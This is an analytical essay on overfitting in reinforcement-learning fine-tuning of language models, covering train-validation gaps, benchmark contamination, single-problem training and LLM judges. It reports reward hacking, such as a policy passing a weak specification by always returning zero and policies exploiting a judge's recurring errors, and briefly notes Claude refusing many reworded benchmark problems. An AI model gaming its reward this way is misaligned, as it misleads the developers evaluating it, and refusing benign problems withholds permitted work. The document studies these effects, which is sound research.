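By the end of training, the policy had seen each training task about 13 times. Its reward on those tasks was still rising, but its reward on held-out tasks was not, which Tan interprets as overfitting.

That is probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Tan measured validation reward with one answer to each of the 265 tasks, and training reward on training batches of 16 tasks with eight answers each. If the training reward of 0.752 comes from a single batch, its standard error is about 0.08, under the same assumptions as the table of prompt numbers, and the 95% interval for the final gap runs from about 0.04 to 0.38. Better evidence for a real gap is that training reward exceeded validation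 reward on average over the run. The fall in validation reward from 0.581 to 0.539 adds little evidence. Tan checked validation reward every five steps, and the 0.581 in the table is the highest value, so a later drop of four points is about what chance alone could produce.

The validation reward can also overstate how well the policy solves tasks, because the verifier checks code only against the specification it receives, and some specifications were weak. One validation task required only that the answer not be negative, and the policy passed by always returning zero. Like exploiting a judge's recurring errors, this raises both the training and validation rewards without changing the gap between them, so comparing the two sets cannot reveal it.

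Tan then used ratings by Claude Opus 4.5 to filter out tasks with weak or leaky specifications, and trained again on a wider pool. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward fell over the same 30 steps, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the gap stayed between −0.05 and −0.01. The policy didn't overfit by the usual test, even though it lost most of what it had learned.

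In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), Ye, Dang and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version that, every ten steps, discarded all but the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. Ordinary GRPO earned clearly more reward in training but did only marginally better on test problems. Ye and colleagues conclude that the extra reward reflected hidden overfitting.

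The evidence, plotted curves for two models without error bars, is too thin for that conclusion. The researchers never scored the same checkpoint on both the training and test problems under the same settings. Sharpening could also raise the reward on sampled answers without memorisation. Scoring both final policies on their training problems and on the test problems would show whether the ordinary policy has the larger gap.

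### The Oracle Performance Gap

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask how much a model would gain from training on the test itself. They train one copy on a benchmark's training split and another, the oracle, on its test split, then evaluate both on the test split.

Oracle Performance Gap = (oracle's test accuracy − ordinary policy's test accuracy) / oracle's test accuracy

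For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, the oracle scored 40.00% and the ordinary copy scored 31.02% after supervised fine-tuning, a gap of (40.00 − 31.02) / 40.00 = 22.45%. With GRPO rewarding correct answers, both copies scored 64.62%, so the gap was zero. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap ranged from 4.7% to 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning and from −0.8% to 1.1% for GRPO. The gap was also at most about 1.1% with another reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a Llama model, and on three question-answering datasets outside mathematics.

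A train-validation gap compares one policy's scores on training and held-out prompts, whereas the Oracle Performance Gap compares the test scores of that policy and an oracle trained on the test prompts. If the prompts are split randomly into equal halves, the two measures should agree on average, apart from the division, because each policy should score about as well on its own training prompts. The measures differ when one split is larger or harder than the other. The Oracle Performance Gap then has the advantage of testing both policies on the same problems, although they have trained on different amounts of data.

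The contrast between the two training methods is hard to interpret. The untrained model scored 62.20% on MATH, so supervised fine-tuning made it much worse, even when it trained on the test problems. A gap between two models that both got worse is weak evidence about how well imitation generalises. The gap also depends on the format of the examples. The copy that scored 31.02% learned from a teacher's written reasoning. A copy that learned from plain question-answer pairs scored 17.20%, which would make the gap 57%. On HeadQA, a set of Spanish medical exam questions, the reported scores for the supervised oracles match the untrained models' to two decimal places at both model sizes, which may be a copying error.

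For GRPO, dividing the gap by the oracle's whole score obscures how small the oracle's improvement was. A more informative measure is the share of that improvement the ordinary policy also achieved.

| Benchmark, 3-billion model, GRPO | Untrained | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | Oracle Performance Gap | Share of the oracle's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00% | 100% |
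| GSM8K | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07% | 81% |
| HeadQA | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49% | 97% |

On GSM8K, a gap of about 1% is almost a fifth of the improvement. On MATH, training on the test itself added only 2.4 points, so the zero gap there is weak evidence about generalisation. HeadQA is the strongest case, with a gain of more than 12 points that carried over almost completely. Chen and colleagues' reported intervals are mostly below one point either way, but they come from ten evaluation runs and leave out variation between training runs.

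A value near zero may mean that the policy learned a skill that works equally well on both splits. Chen and colleagues prefer a more critical reading, in which the two splits are so alike that holding one out no longer tests much. These readings are nearly the same, since in both the test problems require only what the training problems teach. The value would also be near zero if training had barely changed the policy, or if pretraining had already included both splits. A model that has seen some of the answers can still improve with training. Leaked data therefore remains possible even though training beat the untrained baseline, which Chen and colleagues cite as evidence against it. The number of passes may also matter, since their policies made five passes over the data, which leaves less chance to memorise than Tan's thirteen.

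### Where differences reappeared

Chen and colleagues suspected that averages obscured real differences, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate policy on each level. Averaged over all levels, the five 7-billion-parameter policies scored almost the same, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the policy trained on those problems scored 64.0%, while the other four averaged 54.9%. On the easiest level, the policy trained on those problems led the average of the other four by less than three points.

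The 64.0% is a score on training problems, so part of that nine-point lead may come from memorisation. Chen and colleagues also conclude that training on hard problems transfers to easy ones but not the reverse. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model give little support for this conclusion. It scored 95.5% on the easiest level before any training, which left little room for improvement, and 94.5% after training on the hardest level.

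In another test on held-out problems, the 3-billion-parameter model's results fit the claim better. The model scored 78.5% on a balanced test set after training on the hardest level, 72.0% after training on the easiest, and 69.0% before training. The scores for each level move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only 40 problems per level. The researchers also chose each checkpoint by its score on the same test set.

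For the distribution test, they converted about 45,000 problems into numerical vectors that place similar problems close together. They trained a policy on 2,000 problems from the middle of one cluster and tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each set further from the training problems than the one before.

| Change from the untrained model, in points | Closest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
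| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

With 80 problems, a loss of 3.75 points is only three problems, which is weak evidence that training did harm on distant problems. The steady decline in both models is harder to attribute to chance. It is also consistent with the near-zero Oracle Performance Gap, because a random split gives both sets the same mixture of topics and therefore tests only the closest kind of transfer.

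### Held-out problems that the model has already seen

A prompt held out of fine-tuning can still have appeared in pretraining, and such leaks make a policy look as if it generalises better than it does. Suppose the answers to 40% of the problems in both the training and held-out sets appeared in pretraining, and the policy always gets those problems right. If the gap on the remaining problems is 20 points, the measured gap across all problems is only 12.

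*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for such leaks in four base models, which have had only pretraining. Each model received a few solved examples and a question, and then kept writing past its answer. A test problem counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of coding problems. The other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1% of the GSM8K test set. None of the four reproduced any of MATH-500. The test didn't include the Qwen models used in most experiments on judges.

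To correct for leaks, the study marks every leaked problem wrong, which cuts ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.21% to 17.21%. The corrected score is only a lower bound on ability, since a model with 80.1% of the problems leaked can't score above 19.9%. These figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the problems it recited and about 86% of the rest. That six-point difference is a better guide to how much reciting helped than the drop in score, although the model may also have partly memorized problems that it couldn't reproduce word for word.

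Failing to detect contamination is weaker evidence than detecting it. Many developers filter training data by searching for strings of words that also appear in a benchmark, but *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that these filters often miss rephrased questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the method and on the access researchers had, not as proof of clean data.

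### New and modified problems

Writing new problems avoids the leak rather than detecting it. However, the comparison then measures the effect of everything a developer did to a model, not just one training run.

| Measure | What it compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Train-validation gap | One policy on its training prompts and on held-out ones | How much of the training score depends on having trained on those prompts? |
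| Oracle Performance Gap | Two policies on the same test | How much would training on the test itself have helped? |
| Newly written test | One model on a public benchmark and on new problems like it | How much of the benchmark score comes from exposure to the benchmark? |
| Modified test | One model on original and altered problems | Does the ability survive a change in wording, format or requirements? |

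The main problem with a newly written test is matching the old one's difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had annotators write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that matched GSM8K in the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers. When other annotators tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. People solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes. The most useful check used two language models from before GSM8K's release, which could not have seen the benchmark and did about equally well on both sets.

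Several model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Models that gave the GSM8K test problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, so memorisation explains part of the drop but probably not all. Even strongly affected models could still reason. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

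The latest comparable results are for coding agents, and the drops are larger. According to Epoch AI, the developers of the DeepSWE benchmark wrote its 113 tasks from scratch to limit contamination. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

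These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points may overstate the overfitting, because the modified tasks could be harder. The comparison includes no equivalent of Zhang and colleagues' older models, which would show how many points a model loses without exposure. A different benchmark, Terminal-Bench, provides more direct evidence. An automatic judge counted 9 of 63 tasks on which Kimi-K3.1-Pro, while solving them, stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. It counted one such task for the model's predecessor.

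Smaller changes test whether a skill depends on how a problem looks. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found that rewordings such as "5 dollars" for "$5" changed three models' answers on 29% to 45% of GSM8K problems. Any loss of accuracy was smaller, since some answers changed from wrong to right. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 text transformations to math competition problems. Leading models kept most of their accuracy, while some open-weight models lost up to 54% of theirs on average. Claude refused many of the transformed prompts, and a refusal lowers the score without measuring mathematical ability.

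Reinforcement learning can make a model depend on the prompt template used in training. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) measures how much accuracy changes when the wording around a question differs from that template. For a Qwen2.5 model that also reads images, the change was about zero before training, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points after GRPO with a single template. Training with several templates reduced the drop to 1.1 points, and a newer Qwen model had a smaller drop to begin with. A random split would not have revealed the effect, because the training and held-out prompts would have used the same template.

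## What dataset size does to the gap

More training data usually narrows the train-validation gap, but "dataset size" can refer to any of three quantities:

- the number of distinct prompts that the policy trains on
- the number of answers that the policy samples for each prompt over the whole run
- the number of labelled examples that developers use to build or tune the judge

The number of prompts, the number of sampled answers and the number of labelled examples used to tune the judge can be very different within one run. A policy can sample a million answers to a single prompt, and a judge tuned on 15 labelled examples can grade answers to thousands of prompts.

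### Memorised answers and general methods

A policy can raise its training score by memorising the answer to each prompt or by learning a method that works on many prompts. It has to memorise each answer separately but only has to learn the method once. Suppose memorising an answer takes 50 attempts at its prompt, and learning a method takes 5,000 attempts at any mixture of prompts. With 8 prompts, the policy can memorise every answer in 400 attempts, long before it has learned the method. With 2,048 prompts, memorising every answer would take about 100,000 attempts, so the policy learns the method first.

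Early memorisation also cuts off further learning, because under GRPO a prompt teaches nothing once all its answers earn the same reward.

Adding prompts without adding steps also means fewer attempts at each prompt. A run of 300 steps with 64 prompts per step uses each prompt 2,400 times if the dataset has 8 prompts, but only about 9 times if it has 2,048. A smaller gap with the larger dataset could therefore come from the variety of prompts or from less repetition.

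A model trained against a fixed judge may learn to exploit a recurring flaw in that judge, such as a preference for long answers, which raises its scores on new prompts as well as on the training prompts. Adding training prompts discourages memorisation but not this kind of exploitation, so it won't necessarily shrink the gap between the judge's scores and the true quality of the answers.

### How many levels CoinRun needed

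Researchers measured the effect of dataset size in video games before they measured it in language models. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game where a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so the OpenAI team could make as many levels as it wanted and draw training and test levels from the same distribution.

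Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on a practically unlimited supply. Every training run was repeated five times with two kinds of neural network. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
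| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, agents with either the small or the deeper network completed nearly every training level but failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network's gap fell below two points at 4,000 levels, and the small network's did so at 16,000. The deeper network's gap narrowed almost entirely because its test score rose. About a third of the narrowing in the small network's gap came from a falling training score, so its test score rose by less than the gap shrank.

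The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the task as well as the network. In a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues found a gap of almost 12 points at 16,000 levels, which closed only at about 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun, the average training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,600 levels, then rose to 15.2 at about 410,000. The researchers think a large set contains enough easy levels to teach skills that the hard ones require.

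These agents started with random weights, so they had to learn everything from the levels. A language model starts with what it learned in pretraining, so it may need far fewer prompts.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the RLVR training set to one mathematics problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extra pretraining on mathematics. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers per copy, or 1,024 answers per step.

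| Training problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training on one problem worked as well as training on all 1,209. To choose that problem, the researchers first trained on the full set and ranked the problems by how much the policy's accuracy on each varied during the run. Most of the other problems they tried individually also raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 30 points or more, so the effect didn't depend on a lucky choice. They picked checkpoints by benchmark score, so differences of a point or less between rows mean little.

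The researchers followed two of these runs closely. In both, training accuracy levelled off before step 100, but test accuracy still rose afterwards. In the first run, the training problem was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, and average test accuracy rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. The second run used a geometry problem, and test accuracy rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

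Visible overfitting came very late, after about 1,400 steps on the wind problem and 1,800 on the geometry problem. By step 1,860, the policy answered the wind problem with multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation. Its answers to MATH-500 problems were still readable, and 74% of them were correct.

Test accuracy kept rising even though nearly every training answer earned the same reward, partly because the training objective included an entropy bonus, a term that encourages the policy to keep its word choices varied. Without the bonus, test accuracy improved little after step 150. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the bonus pushes the policy to try new ways of writing the solution, while the reward keeps those solutions correct.

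The train-validation gap is almost meaningless in a run that trains on one problem. Training accuracy soon reaches 100%, however well the policy does on other problems, and the final gap of about 26 points is mostly because MATH-500 contains harder problems.

### How much the problem itself taught

If training on one problem works as well as training on 1,209, it may have taught the model little mathematics and mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Several of Wang and colleagues' controls support this explanation.

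The starting model put its final answer in the required box on only 60% of MATH-500 problems, and it often ended by repeating itself. When the researchers rewarded any answer that the checker could read, right or wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 65.0 and the six-benchmark average rose to 28.7. Those increases are 77% and 61% of the gains from rewarding correct answers on the same 1,209 problems. The researchers also put the wind problem, with a solution that the model had written, into the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter version without any training. Its accuracy rose from 51.0 to 75.4, compared with 79.2 after training on the problem. The small model reached 57.0 even when they changed the reference answer to a wrong number that it could learn to produce.

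Random rewards have a similar effect. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Incorrect reference answers | 24.1 |
| Correct answer to one problem | 26.0 |
| Correct answers to the full set | 29.1 |

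Training on one correct answer beat random rewards by only 4.6 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the single-problem gain on this model probably has little to do with the problem.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule, which they say amplifies behaviors already common in the model. One such behavior, writing code as a way of reasoning, rose from 65% of answers to over 90%.

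Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for this, and Gupta and Joshi cite the key evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers.

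Measurement problems may also inflate the gains, because any reward will seem to help if a paper understates the starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models depend heavily on the prompt format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

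*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two checkpoints of the same model identical stored answers with identical random rewards, and the outcomes differed. The difference can't come from which answers happened to be rewarded, so the effect must depend on what the model had already learned. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question.

A small experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also supports the idea that training brings out existing ability. The experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence instead of correctness. The highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, yet the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. Two test problems are too few to show how often this happens.

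Existing ability doesn't fully explain the results. When the wind problem was the only training data, rewarding correct answers beat rewarding the format by 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on average. The content of the problem also mattered. When Wang and colleagues cut it down to its hardest step, finding the cube root of 2,048, the average score fell from 35.0 to 30.0.

Larger training sets also regained their advantage with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had fewer easy gains left because it had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model's answers. Its average score rose by 6.9 points with one problem, 9.4 with four, 10.5 with sixteen, and more with all 1,209. With one problem, its performance began to decline after about 100 steps. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) also found that performance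 with one training example levelled off early and trailed full-set GRPO on most benchmarks.

### From 8 problems to 2,048

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, varied the number of problems more systematically. They trained Qwen and Llama models on sets of 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048 problems, rewarding correct answers. For each model, they kept only problems it sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and drew the sets at random within levels of difficulty.

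The number of training problems a model needs to generalise well depends strongly on the model. For Qwen models trained on mathematics and science, accuracy on new problems from the same field hardly depended on the number of training problems. Llama models needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

When trained on 8 mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached its maximum training reward in 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Fast improvement on a small training set was therefore a sign of memorisation. The Qwen models lost their advantage on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. There, they too levelled off sooner and did better with more problems.

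Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two model families to pretraining. To test this, they further pretrained a Llama model on mathematics, and its behaviour in reinforcement learning became more like Qwen's.

They also report that early learning is not strongly limited by data, based on a comparison of the small and large runs at the step where the small run levels off. For the Llama model on mathematics, that is step 55, when the run with 2,048 problems has gone through its set less than twice. The comparison shows that extra problems don't speed up the first few steps, but most of the large run's training comes after that point.

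*Learning from Less* (2026) shows the same problem with using a fixed number of training steps. In runs of 300 steps, small sets of mixed difficulty did better than larger sets of uniform difficulty. But validation scores for the mixed sets were still rising at step 300, so the larger mixed sets may have needed more steps.

### Subsets of standard benchmarks

Chen and colleagues' Oracle Performance Gap compares a policy with one trained on the test problems. They also trained policies on parts of each training set. The table gives test accuracy for their 7-billion-parameter model. Its last column is the gain from a tenth of the data divided by the gain from all of it.

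| Benchmark | Untrained | 10% of the data | 50% | 100% | Share of gain from the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 73.64 | 73.04 | 74.04 | 92% |
| DeepScaleR | 35.70 | 42.05 | 42.84 | 42.36 | 95% |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 72.94 | 74.39 | 75.20 | 90% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 88.76 | 91.14 | 91.72 | 11% |

Training on 750 MATH problems, a tenth of the training set, worked nearly as well as training on all 7,500. On GSM8K, training on a tenth of the data led to almost no improvement, although this is the easiest of the three mathematics benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model had similar results on GSM8K, scoring 83.02 before training, 82.95 after training on a tenth of the data, and 87.04 after training on all of it.

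Chen and colleagues write that the Oracle Performance Gap stayed low at every training-set size, but their GSM8K figures fit that description less well. For reinforcement learning on a tenth of the data, about 750 problems, the gap works out to 3.4% for the larger model and 5.7% for the smaller one. Supervised fine-tuning on the full set had a gap of about 4.7% for both models, which they treat as a real failure to generalise. On this benchmark, reinforcement learning with the smaller training set looks little better.

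Undertraining could produce the same numbers. If the policies made the same number of passes over each subset, the 10% runs had only a tenth as many updates as the full runs. The results also include only test accuracy, not the subset policies' scores on their own training problems, so we can't tell how the train-validation gap changed. All of these runs rewarded correct answers. The next section covers judges, including Kenton and colleagues' experiment with 20% of their training prompts.

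### Counting answers instead of prompts

Reinforcement learning samples several answers to each prompt, while supervised fine-tuning often uses only one. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning can seem to need far less data in results like these. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much of the difference comes from the number of answers per prompt.

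The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling eight answers per problem. Its average mathematics score rose from 42.7 to 50.9, and its average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. They then fine-tuned copies of the original model on one correct written answer to each of the same problems, about 15,000 answers in total. These copies did about as well as the GRPO-trained model on mathematics but worse on general reasoning. Next, the researchers built three supervised training sets, each matched to the GRPO run in a different way.

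| What the supervised set matched | Number of answers | General reasoning compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that GRPO solved at least once | about 10,000 | worse |
| Correct answers sampled during GRPO | about 39,000 | slightly worse |
| All answers sampled during GRPO | about 138,000 | about equal or better |

The largest set includes about 98,000 answers with wrong final results, and adding them still helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that such answers contain useful correct steps. They also had a language model label the solution methods and found that larger sets covered more of the rare ones. Extra answers to the same problem can therefore add variety even though the number of prompts stays the same.

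In Wang and colleagues' run, which trained on only the wind problem, the policy had sampled about 1.4 million answers by the time it visibly overfitted, ten times as many as in Hou and colleagues' GRPO run on about 17,000 problems. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning needs less data, because training on one problem saves the work of collecting problems and reference answers but not computation.

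The matched comparison is also limited because much of the supervised data came from the policy that GRPO had already trained. Supervised fine-tuning therefore benefited from answers found through reinforcement learning. The best mixture took 90% of its answers from that policy and 10% from a larger model.

The general-reasoning scores may also partly measure formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 10%, the GRPO policy scored 45.7%, and a model fine-tuned on one answer per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%. A score so far below chance suggests the model often failed to give its choice in a format that could be scored.

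### Judges tuned on too few examples

A judge can also overfit. If developers adjust it until it agrees with a small set of human labels, it may fit the peculiarities of that set and have its own train-validation gap. When a policy is then trained against that judge, the judge's errors on new answers produce a judge-truth gap.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives a small example from a code-review system. The judge rated code directories from 1 to 5, and an automatic process repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings. The judge matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

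The full set of 54 directories includes the original 15, so the drop on new directories was larger than these figures suggest. Agreement was 12 of 15 on the original directories and 28 of 54 overall, so it was 16 of 39, or 41%, on the new ones. However, senior engineers had rated only the original 15. A model calibrated to their ratings had supplied the reference ratings for the other 39, so some of the drop may come from the model's errors.

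A larger set gave a better result in the same project. Wahi divided 100 contract-review cases into 81 for tuning an agent's instructions and 19 for testing. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 points on the test cases, though the test gain amounts to only two more passing cases.

Fine-tuning a judge's weights takes many more examples than tuning its instructions, and reward models need thousands of comparisons to do much better than chance. Even then, the examples may not cover the answers the judge later has to grade. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 8 and 24 billion parameters on olympiad-style mathematics. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one, regardless of which came first.

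Nearly all the judges were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, and the largest judge's accuracy usually dropped the most. This could distort the train-validation gap if developers train the judge and the policy on the same questions. The judge would then grade the policy's answers to those questions more accurately than its answers to held-out ones, so some of the difference between the two scores would come from the judge.

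Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models also did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Part of that drop may be because the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. A fairer test compares a judge trained on the weaker models' answers with one trained on the stronger models' answers, using the same answers from the stronger models to test both. The judge trained on the stronger models' answers did better in every setting, by up to 7.6 points.

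The same problem arises when a judge scores a policy in training, because the policy's answers change at every step while the judge's training data stays the same. The shift is probably worse than the one Singh and colleagues measured, because the newer models in their study had not been trained to score well with those judges.

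## Does training on a judge generalise worse than training on correct answers?

In the most direct comparison so far, reward carried over to new problems better for a policy trained on a judge than for one trained on an answer checker, but the judge-trained policy solved fewer of those problems. It is less clear whether gains in true accuracy on the training problems carry over less well when a policy is trained on a judge.

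### Two arms of a Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues published this comparison in August 2026. They designed the study to test debate, where a second player criticises each answer before the judge votes, but they also included two simpler arms. In both, they trained the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on private mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They randomly assigned half the problems to training and half to validation.

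For each problem, the policy reasoned in a hidden section and then wrote a visible solution ending in a boxed answer. In the judge arm, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read the problem and the visible solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. It had no access to the reference answer, and its weights were frozen. The reward was the share of eight verdicts that were favourable. The RLVR arm rewarded correct final answers. Both arms penalised badly formatted answers.

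When asked to solve the problems itself, Flash Lite got 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of the validation problems right. The two halves were therefore about equally hard, so difficulty can't explain a large gap between them.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To follow the judge's reliability during training, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well yes-or-no verdicts agree with the truth:

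MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN correct ones. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and actual correctness is 0.61. Later in training, 70 answers are still correct, but the judge now accepts 68 of them and 24 of the wrong ones. The MCC drops to 0.29, while the judge's accuracy drops only from 84% to 74%. Accuracy drops less because most answers are correct and the judge accepts nearly all of those.

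Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as their working definition of reward hacking. The coefficient can also fall for an innocent reason, as an equivalent formula shows:

MCC = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (acceptance × (1 − acceptance)))

A judge's MCC can fall as the policy becomes more accurate, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61 when the policy is right 70% of the time, but 0.49 when it is right 90% of the time. Accuracy in the judge arm varied much less, and a rise from 66% to 73% would lower this judge's MCC by only about 0.01. The steady decline that the team observed must therefore mostly reflect a change in how often the judge accepted correct or wrong answers.

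### What happened in each arm

| | Judge's verdicts as reward | Correct answers as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 3 | 1 |
| Peak validation accuracy | 72.6% | 77.3% |
| Validation accuracy after the peak | fell while reward rose | levelled off |
| Train-validation gap in reward | small | much larger |
| Effect of using 20% of the training problems | gap widened a little | gap widened a lot |

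The policy started slightly below Flash Lite's 66.7%, so at its best the judge-trained policy achieved a little more than half of RLVR's improvement. Even this overstates what a developer with only a judge could expect, because the team found the peak by checking answers against the references. Without references, the developer would see the reward still rising and train past the peak.

The difference of 4.7 points is probably real. The 95% interval for RLVR's peak starts at 75.9%, which is 3.3 points above the judge arm's 72.6%. However, the intervals are too narrow, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because they treat several answers to one problem as independent. They also can't include variation between RLVR runs, since there was only one.

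Coding experiments show a similar pattern. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems. The model's best score on held-out problems was 0.900 when real unit tests supplied the reward, 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model predicted the test results instead, and 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model predicted them. The model scored 0.487 before this training, so it improved even with the weaker judge. Each judge was used in only one training run.

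Kenton and colleagues repeated the training on a random fifth of the problems, with the other settings unchanged. Under both RLVR and the judge, training reward rose faster and validation accuracy was worse than with the full set. Validation reward was also clearly lower under RLVR. Under the judge, it rose more slowly after an initial period, but the difference was smaller. Some of what the policy learned from the judge was therefore specific to the training problems. Repeating each problem more often may also explain part of the difference.

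### The explanation from recurring errors

Kenton and colleagues write in the main text that they don't understand why the RLVR gap is larger, but they suggest a reason in an appendix on the smaller dataset. The errors that a policy can exploit in a judge may be much the same on every question (the recurring errors described earlier), whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. Learning to convince the judge would then generalise more easily than learning to solve problems.

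One of their examples shows how the two can occur in the same answer. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

The policy's solution counts only the cases where letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed next. The order then depends only on which of the first seven letters remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some of the others before it arrives. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities instead of one, and summing over every set of remaining letters gives 704.

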